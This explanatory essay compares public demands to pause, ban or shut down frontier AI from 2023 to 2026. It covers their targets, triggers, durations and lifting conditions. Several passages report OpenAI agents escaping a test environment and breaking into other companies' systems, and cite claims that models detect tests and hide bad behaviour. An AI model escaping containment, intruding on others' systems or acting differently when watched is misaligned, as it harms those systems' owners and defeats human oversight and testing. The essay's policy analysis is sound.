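# Demands to stop frontier AI: what they would halt and when the halt would end

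## What does a demand to stop frontier AI consist of?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. Since March 2023, campaigners, researchers and legislators have asked these companies or governments to stop this work, through open letters, a magazine op-ed, draft treaties and a bill in the US Congress. Some demands would halt the largest computations for six months, while others would permanently ban one kind of system and leave most of the industry alone.

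The worries behind the demands are largely shared, including by some people who do not call for a halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists loss of control (AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended, and people cannot stop them), misuse by someone who wants a biological weapon or a cyberattack, war between rival states, and a concentration of power in very few hands. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, also raised the loss of work, asking in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, names loss of control, misuse and economic disruption in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he proposes to slow down while training continues.

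### How companies make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Making one begins with research, in which staff, and increasingly AI systems, try out new methods in small experiments. The training run follows, starting with pretraining, which is usually its largest part. Thousands of chips process an enormous amount of text and other data. The model predicts the next fragment, and after each batch of predictions a procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors slightly.

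A pretrained model can continue a text but is a poor assistant until post-training makes it useful. One common post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. The company's staff then use the model for safety tests, and also to write code and run experiments for the next model. The company may later release the model to the public. Every answer, inside the company or outside, requires inference, which means running the trained model. Using more computation on each answer often makes the answers better, so a model can become more useful after its training has ended.

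A government or company can stop any one of these stages and leave the others running. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, treat the abilities to restrict training, post-training and inference as three separate capacities that a government might need. They point out that if dangerous systems already exist, limiting training does little, and the government has to control inference.

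In the summer of 2026, a government order led one AI company to withdraw finished models, and another company chose to pause its own training. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its newest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. By July 1 it had restored access, after training a filter against the method outsiders could use to get around the models' safeguards. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A ban on public release alone would not have covered these agents,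 because they escaped from an internal test.

Some plans would restrict what training needs. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new advanced AI chips, which rival states could verify fairly easily because few factories can produce them. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a treaty that would cap the computation used in training runs, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that raises general capabilities. Inference on existing systems would stay legal.

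The demands compared here mostly concern the pace of AI development, rather than switching off a system that is already misbehaving. The legal scholar Perez (2026) distinguishes the two in *The Law of Stop*, pointing out that proposals about pace leave open who may halt a running system and on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill of July 2026, takes its name from the problem of halting a running system.

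Many of these demands need a way to measure the size of a training run. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text, so a model with 200 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that total computation was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

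Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that give the same capability for less computation. Developers can use it to build stronger models without exceeding a fixed limit on computation. For this reason, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that a cap on training computation alone would not pause AI development.

### The parts of a demand

A demand to stop frontier AI has up to six parts: a target, an addressee, exceptions, a trigger, a duration and a condition for lifting the halt. Few demands state all six, and the missing parts matter as much as the stated ones.

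The target is the activity or kind of system that would stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute targeted an activity, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. Its October 2025 statement targeted a kind of system, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, reads it as leaving ordinary AI development alone (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). Each ban defines superintelligence in its own way, and none uses the word as the White House now does. In September 2026 President Trump ordered a rebranding of AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

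The addressee of a demand is whoever has to act. The 2023 letter asked "all AI labs" to act, and governments to step in if the labs did not agree quickly. A bill in Congress would bind people and companies within US jurisdiction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, addresses all states, on the ground that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

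Exceptions specify what may continue during a halt. The Future of Life Institute exempted systems already on the market and most AI research, and said that its pause applied only to the largest developers' frontier training runs. Exceptions can change a demand a good deal, since a halt to training that permits inference leaves every current product in place, while a halt to both would close services that people use every day.

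A trigger is an event or finding that starts a stop not yet in force. The 2023 letter had none, since its pause was to begin immediately. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities in a model. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Some companies have written triggers into their own policies. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its "critical" risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes Meta's process for such a pause as detailed, but finds that it doesn't cover withdrawing a model that people already use.

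People disagree about whether a stop should wait for a trigger. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so a stop that waits for proof of danger may come after the dangerous model exists. The drawback is that their approach also halts work that might have turned out harmless.

A demand can have a duration, a lifting condition, both or neither. A duration is a length of time, and a lifting condition is something that has to happen before the work may resume. The 2023 letter set a minimum of six months. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prevent superintelligence for two decades, according to the summary by Barnett and colleagues. The 2025 statement sets no duration, but would keep its prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence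 safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

A halt can also be lifted in stages. Finke separates a relaxation condition, which loosens a restriction (by raising the cap on training computation, say), from a termination condition, which ends the agreement permanently. Existing law offers little guidance on writing such conditions. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop in only seven, none of which fully specified when operation may resume.

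### Two pauses on one drug

Two "pauses" can differ greatly, as an example from medicine shows. Suppose a company sells a new heart drug and reports of side effects come in. A patients' association asks the company to pause sales for six months, starting today. People who already take the drug may continue, and sales resume after six months regardless of what anyone has learned by then.

A group of doctors also asks for a pause, but writes to every health ministry in the world. They want the ministries to forbid the manufacture of this drug and all its chemical relatives, except for the small batches that trials need. Their pause would begin only if a second patient died. It would have no set length and would end when completed trials showed that the drug did more good than harm.

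The two requests differ in target, addressee, exceptions, trigger, duration and lifting condition. A newspaper could still report both under the same headline.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug in a warehouse hurts nobody, so a regulator can let a company make it and withhold it from sale until the trials are complete. Scher and colleagues do not think this order is safe for the most capable AI, and want the halt to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Others would allow the training but withhold the release, and this difference accounts for much of the disagreement about what to halt.

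### Pause, ban and abolition

A pause is a stop meant to end after a set time or when a condition is met. A ban is a legal prohibition, which may be conditional or permanent. Abolition is the position that nobody should ever build a certain kind of AI, whatever researchers later learn about its safety.

The categories overlap in practice. The 2025 statement calls for a "prohibition" but includes conditions for lifting it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a bill that combines a ban with a pause. The bill would prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running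 and had set rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the ban as permanent and the pause as temporary. Even a permanent ban is not quite abolition, because a later Congress could repeal it.

Fewer people have advocated abolition in writing. Finke cites a 2023 work by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, for the view that people should never develop AI beyond certain levels of capability, and notes that a treaty on that basis would need no provision for relaxing it. In an exchange that thezvi records, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected more to a conditional ban than to abolition. He said he would have kept silent about a statement that superintelligence should never exist, but "until proven safe" troubled him because he could not see how existing research could go on under that rule.

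### The main demands, March 2023 to December 2026

The table also includes three demands from outside the documents above. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The other two demands come from PauseAI and Stop AI, protest groups with different aims.

Two of the entries are not demands to stop. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, but they did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" but calls for a slowdown, with speed limits on recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems help to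 build more capable successors, which then do the same.

| Date | Author | Target | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| March 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Large training runs worldwide | Indefinite |
| From 2023 | PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | When developers can build them safely and under democratic control |
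| 2023 | Anthony Aguirre | AI beyond certain levels of capability | Never |
| 2024 | Andrea Miotti and colleagues | Superintelligence | After two decades |
| From 2024 | Stop AI | Superintelligence | Never |
| July 2025 | Barnett and colleagues | Production of new advanced AI chips | No date |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
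| November 2025 | Aaron Scher and colleagues | Training above a computing limit, and research that would undermine the limit | Consensus that methods for keeping superintelligence to human aims work |
| July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | Nothing yet; tools for pacing automated AI development | Does not apply |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence; other advanced AI development | Never for the first; for the second, when a federal agency has rules and reviews in place |
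| September and November 2026 | Amodei | The pace of capability gains, including recursive self-improvement | No fixed date; he hopes to gain "an extra year or two" |

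## What did the 2023 letter ask for with its six-month pause?

The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote it with advice from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign it.

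### The clauses of the demand

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". Few labs could have trained such a system in 2023, and the institute said in its FAQ that the demand was really aimed at "a very small pool of actors".

The pause also had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Companies would have had to announce that they had stopped and let outsiders check. Fortune (2023) pointed out when the letter appeared that the institute did not explain how the checking would work. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president, later told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that large chip facilities use so much power that they can be detected from space. But a satellite cannot show whether the chips are training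 a new model, which would have broken the pause, or only answering questions with an old one.

The institute called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. It did not define "quickly", name any government, or say how long the moratorium should last. The six-month minimum applied to the companies' voluntary pause, and it is unclear whether it also applied to a compulsory one.

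### A clock and a test

News reports mostly described the six-month halt, but the letter also set a condition with no date. The institute wrote that people should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This confidence had to be well justified, and higher for systems with larger potential effects. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student paper based on interviews with signatories, calls the quoted sentence the letter's thesis and notes that the institute printed it in bold.

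The six-month limit and the test fit together most naturally if the six months were time to work out how to apply the test. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". A company could then have resumed training by showing that it complied.

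The letter is less clear about what should have happened if the protocols were not ready after six months. Training could restart under the six-month limit but not under the test, because nobody would yet have grounds for confidence. The words "at least" allow a longer pause, but the institute did not specify who would extend it or whose confidence counted. Its FAQ dropped "at least", described the call as a pause "for 6 months", and conceded that the new rules and institutions it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Under the FAQ's version, companies could have resumed training before any regulator could apply the test.

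The letter quotes OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast the computation used for new models grows. The institute added, "That point is now," so it probably did not expect companies to return to their old pace after the six months.

### Work for the six months, and work left alone

Besides the protocols, the institute wanted AI research to focus on making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. It asked developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks that identify AI-generated content, auditing, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. In April 2023 it followed up with a policy brief. *FLI report* (Stein-Perlman,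 2023) lists the brief's seven recommendations, which include mandatory outside audits and regulated access to computing power but not a moratorium.

The letter exempted existing products and most research, so ChatGPT could stay on sale and companies could keep improving GPT-4. Russell complained of "a lot of misunderstanding" because some people thought the letter banned AI research (the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*).

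### The trouble with "more powerful than GPT-4"

The institute named no measure of power. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported an objection from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Power could be measured in at least three ways: by the number of weights in a model, the computation used to train it, or its test results. These measures can rank the same models differently. For example, a company might use half of GPT-4's computation but much better data to train a model that beats GPT-4 on most exams. A limit on computation would permit this training run, while a limit on test results would forbid it, but the company would discover this only after training the model.

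A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will take before it begins, which may be why the institute's FAQ suggested a threshold based on computation. But the FAQ contains no number, and OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so a rival that wanted to comply would have had to guess the threshold.

Sam Altman of OpenAI objected that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE (2023)). He added that the letter left out other things OpenAI was doing "on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues (The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*). This is a fair criticism of what the letter aimed to halt, since a pause in training larger models would not have covered post-training or new tools.

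### Who signed, and what they expected

Reuters counted more than 1,800 signatures by March 31. The Future of Life Institute had 27,565 by May 5, and its website later showed 31,810. Struckman and Kupiec give over 50,000, which does not match the institute's counts. Someone shared the letter online before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed to the early list. The institute tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

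The signatories include Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A few research scientists at DeepMind signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

Almost none of the early signatories Struckman and Kupiec heard from had signed with much hope that companies would stop for six months. The pair wrote to 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Others wanted to alert regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. The sample is small and consists of people who chose to reply, so it cannot show what 30,000 signatories thought. But Tegmark, who helped lead the campaign, also told Albergotti that he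 never expected an immediate pause. His main aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

### Did anyone pause?

No company agreed to the pause. When Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, was asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He added that a pause could not work without governments (Fortune (2023)). The letter had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly, but none did. Meyer (2023) reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, said of the calls to pull the plug that she was "not sure there is a single plug".

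In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". OpenAI may therefore have done what the institute wanted for part of the six months without agreeing to it. This did not meet the letter's terms, because nobody verified it and Altman did not promise to wait for safety protocols.

In May 2023 Altman did sign a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but does not call for a pause. Many leading figures who had not signed the March letter signed this one, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

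The six months ran out in September. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the signatories, complained that "no new laws have passed". The institute recommended licences for deploying powerful systems, which developers would receive only after proving that the systems were safe, secure and ethical. This test resembled the one in the letter, but it had no time limit and applied to deployment rather than training.

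A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. Aguirre ran the campaign, and his evidence is investment in computing infrastructure rather than a record of training runs, but nobody seems to dispute that the companies did not pause. He also listed what governments had done since the letter. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. None of these measures stopped a training run. The letter may have helped to put AI on the agenda, but its influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

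### Is six months long enough to matter?

Some critics of the fixed term shared the institute's fears. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate on pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. The organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although several participants had signed the letter.

One reason was that companies were thought to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, they could have obeyed the pause and lost nothing. Altman's statement about GPT-5 is consistent with this, at least for OpenAI.

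Another worry was "compute overhang". Chips keep improving while training is on hold, so the first models after the pause can make a larger jump. Suppose the biggest training run a company can afford grows by 10% a month. After six months it would be 1.1⁶, or about 1.77, times as large. Researchers would then get one model trained with 77% more computation, instead of several models in smaller steps that each gave them a chance to find and fix problems. The worry is more serious for a long pause than for a short one, because companies did not train a new largest model every month anyway.

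Critics also feared that the companies that care most about safety would be the most likely to comply, and that China might not comply at all. The institute replied in its FAQ that six months is too short for others to catch up. That may be true, but six months may also be too short for the leading companies to agree on safety protocols and have outsiders audit them, as the plan called for.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, thought six months was trivial for a different reason. He argued in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* that half a year makes little difference if human-level AI is 30 to 50 years away. He also thought that an AI escaping human control would remain implausible for decades, perhaps centuries. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment. This was far less than Ng had in mind, since the agents did not outwit humanity, but it makes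 escape harder to treat as a remote problem. Amodei made a narrower point about timing in 2026, when he wrote that a pause in 2023 made little sense.

The institute defended a short pause as a beginning. It hoped that companies racing each other would use the time to coordinate, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to keep up. It also thought the proposal could "channel the political will" for slower reforms. One of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents could not think of any time in history when a six-month cool-down would have made the adoption of a technology worse. These are decent reasons for publishing the letter but weaker reasons for choosing six months, because they would apply equally well to four months or twelve.

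Astral Codex Ten describes two alternatives tied to events rather than a fixed period. A "surgical" pause would begin just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have better models to study, and last almost as long as the leaders' advantage. If China were two years behind, the pause could last just under two years. But nobody may recognise the right moment or know the size of the lead. A "regulatory" pause would last until a government agency was ready to examine new models. Either pause could last longer than planned. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the debate (not the Barnett of the MIRI paper on halting AI), pointed out that some supposedly temporary moratoria, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, had become permanent.

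### Present harms

Other critics thought the institute was worried about the wrong things. The letter's first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. All four objected to the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarking, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They wrote in the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms are "real and present" and come from what people and corporations do with automated systems.

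The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in Meyer's summary, pointed to misinformation through careless use, the unpaid use of artists' and writers' work, and leaks of personal data. A pause on future models would not have reduced any of these harms, because the existing systems that caused them were exempt. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, added that a focus on "hypothetical and long-term risks" distracts from the regulation needed now (AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*).

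This criticism is correct about the pause but less fair to the whole letter, which also asks for liability and watermarking and mentions propaganda and lost jobs among the risks. The institute replied in its FAQ that it also cared about discrimination, misinformation and other present harms, and that work on them and on future risks was not "mutually exclusive". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cites, questioned the division between present harms and future risks. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen dangers such as nuclear war. If she is right, even someone who cares only about catastrophe has a reason to regulate the systems that the pause would have left running.

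## Why did the shutdown op-ed reject a time limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder who refused to sign the six-month letter, published his own demand in TIME on March 29, 2023. He respected the signatories and thought six months would be "better than no moratorium", but he believed they had understated the danger. The letter warned about AI that could compete with people, but Yudkowsky was more worried about AI smarter than people, and thought that building it under the conditions of the time would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

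### What Yudkowsky wanted to stop

Yudkowsky called for:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs;
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI;
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which would move down over the years;
- tracking of every GPU sold;
- immediate agreements between countries, so that the forbidden work could not move abroad;
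- no exceptions for governments or militaries;
- a willingness to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, even at the risk of war.

The ceiling has to fall because algorithmic progress would otherwise let developers train ever more capable models beneath it. Yudkowsky didn't say where the ceiling should start, how fast it should fall or how big a "large" training run is.

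He ruled out military exceptions partly because, if the United States stopped first, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. He considered an exception for AI that works only on biology and biotechnology, provided that it was not trained on internet text or to the point where it could talk or plan. But he would have dropped even this exception if it complicated matters.

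Yudkowsky's proposal to close every large GPU cluster went well beyond the letter, which exempted existing products. The chips that train a model can also run it, so the closures would probably have disrupted services such as ChatGPT. He did not say whether those services could keep running on smaller clusters.

### From a fatal first mistake to a halt without a date

Yudkowsky argues that nobody can read a model's weights and find out what the model will pursue, so developers do not know how to make an AI care about people. He expects that an AI that didn't care about people would use the world's resources, including the atoms in human bodies, for something else, and that people could not stop it if it were much smarter than they are.

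Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argued that the first serious failure with AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Developers might not know which training run is the critical one, and he thought a lab could "cross critical lines without noticing". So he wanted the halt to start at once, without waiting for a trigger.

He also thought safety work would be slow. AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to the capabilities of 2023, and making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long". That suggests 30 years or more, but it is a guess by analogy, and the time one research problem took is weak evidence of how long another will take.

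If the first failure is fatal and nobody knows how long the safety work will take, a fixed date is a poor way to end a halt. Suppose governments agree to stop for ten years. If researchers solve the problem in four, the world waits six years longer than necessary. If they need thirty, companies resume twenty years too early and, on Yudkowsky's premises, everyone dies. This reasoning would still allow a minimum term, as long as reaching the end of it was not enough for training to resume. Yudkowsky wrote that he would back a six-month moratorium if there were a plan for survival that needed only those six months, but he knew of no such plan.

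The weakest step in the argument may be the claim that people can't learn enough from failures they survive. OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026 did not kill anyone, and researchers could study what went wrong. But Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, expects some methods that work on weaker systems to fail on much stronger ones. He adds that recent models can usually tell when they are being tested and may hide bad behaviour, so a good test result is less reassuring than it looks. Someone who thinks the lessons from weaker systems do carry over has less reason to stop now and could prefer to build in small steps.

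### What the 2025 book and later statements add

Yudkowsky made the 2023 demand in his own name, but MIRI later moved closer to it. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the organisation said that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research, and that it wanted to make an international agreement among major governments more likely.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty "shutting A.I. down", and that anything less would be a "sad little consolation prize", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. In 2023, by contrast,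 he had called a six-month pause an improvement.

The biggest addition to the 2023 list is a ban on research into more efficient AI algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it under *Why a research ban?* in the book's online supplement. They point to a single 2017 paper that made it practical to train useful language models on commercial chips. If another such discovery let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, a ban would have to become much more intrusive and would fail sooner. They admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking, but they guess that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter about 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. They give no evidence for the 99.9% figure.

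In other ways the later demand is milder. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another page of the supplement, that people could keep using ChatGPT, though it "wouldn't change quite so often". They also favour exceptions for medical AI with adequate oversight, although Yudkowsky was ready to drop that exception in 2023. More uses could continue if inspectors could better check that nobody was using the chips to develop stronger AI.

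Yudkowsky's 2026 essay also emphasizes supervision. He wants a law against further increases in general AI capabilities, with the limit set cautiously because nobody knows how close the danger is. The expensive chips that train and run large models would go into a limited number of data centres, where people could use them only under international supervision. This replaces the demand in his 2023 list to close large clusters outright. His description roughly summarizes the treaty that MIRI drafted in late 2025.

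### Does "indefinite" mean permanent?

Yudkowsky's 2023 article gives no condition for lifting the shutdown. He wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but that it would take "precision and preparation and new scientific insights", and probably a different kind of AI. He did not say how governments could recognise when these requirements had been met, or who should decide. The one measure with a built-in schedule is the ceiling on computing power, which only gets stricter.

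*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, defines a halt as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". The team would begin with an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development everywhere. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), humanity would then probably use it for a long-term halt. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) repeats the team's conclusion that, of four possible responses to advanced AI, only a halt avoids an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. Like the similar test in the Future of Life Institute's letter, the team's condition leaves open whose confidence counts.

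Yudkowsky and Soares do not want the ban to last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they say that it can't, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to make AI or someone would get around the ban. They also say that it shouldn't, because holding humanity at its present level would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and because they want their descendants to be free to become whatever they wish and to explore the stars. They use "indefinite" to mean that nobody can set the end date in advance.

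They would use the halt to develop biotechnology that raises human intelligence until researchers are good enough to get superintelligence right on the first try. Such researchers would, for example, predict that an engineering project would finish on time and within budget only if it really would. Elsewhere in the supplement, under *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they suggest that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough".

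This plan for ending the ban still lacks a test for when to end it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify how much smarter the researchers would have to be, or who would accept their judgement. In the discussion under *New report*, commenters on MIRI's draft treaty disagreed about whether such a gap matters. One thought anything more specific would be "pretty fake" and preferred to leave the decision to people who will know more. Another sympathized with a pause until people could enhance human intelligence, but considered the lack of a good exit plan a serious weakness.

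Declining to specify today what scientists decades from now should believe is reasonable. Offering no procedure for deciding when to end the halt is harder to excuse, because a halt without one could outlast its reasons. A ban that gets harder to enforce every year might also collapse before anyone has solved the safety problem. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this second risk, and write that the question is how much time people can buy and what they can do with it.

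### The airstrike passage

The passage about airstrikes drew most of the attention. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* took Yudkowsky to mean that the world should threaten to "nuke" countries that would not stop. It also objected that China or the United States would start a war by bombing a data centre in the other's territory.

Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers allied in the agreement should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange". On March 31 he explained that he meant the risk that a country would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. He still supported the taboo against using them first. Vice was therefore wrong to read him as proposing a nuclear attack, but its other objection still applies, because a conventional strike on a nuclear power could still start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky accepts that risk. In 2026 he gave the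 example of North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. Diplomats would warn its government to shut the site down, and if it refused, the allies would destroy the site with conventional weapons.

Others said the passage called for violence. Yudkowsky replied that he had asked for a treaty and for states to enforce it, and that all laws ultimately rest on force. In his 2026 essay he adds that lawful force should be predictable and avoidable, so that people know which rules to follow and nobody needs to get hurt if they follow them. He had stated the threat openly because wars can start when one country misjudges what another will fight over.

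The reply works for countries that sign the treaty, but Yudkowsky's article explicitly covers countries that do not. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member that has not attacked first. Yudkowsky conceded that such a strike would be "extraordinary" and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The commenter agreed with Israel's decision but answered that the bombing was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. Yudkowsky is right that he called for action by states, but "enforcing a treaty" is too favourable a description of bombing a country that never joined it.

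Yudkowsky and Soares expect that force would rarely be necessary, since leaders who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence. This depends on persuading leaders of the danger, and the two concede that a leader who sees a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction might still go ahead. In 2023, Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposal.

The argument returned in April 2026, when someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Altman implied that a critical investigative article had prompted the attack, which Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) calls unsubstantiated. The engineer John Alioto blamed Yudkowsky's "violent rhetoric" for helping to create the moment, in a debate that Shapira published as *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and argued that individual violence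 could not achieve his aim, because if one executive or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and continue. In his view, a halt has to apply everywhere to work, and only states can arrange that.

### The demand without near-certainty

Many people who worry about AI do not share Yudkowsky's confidence. Kraus (2025) objects in the title of his review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, still considers extinction the most likely outcome, but says it has become mainstream among AI researchers to think that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of human extinction.

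The case against a fixed date holds even if the chance of catastrophe is 10%. It doesn't require near-certainty, only a serious risk, a failure that nobody can undo and a safety problem that will take an unknown amount of time to solve. The case for tracking chips and lowering the ceiling on training computation over time also holds, because any lasting limit on computation would need both. So does the case for refusing to exempt militaries, because a dangerous system is no safer when an army trains it.

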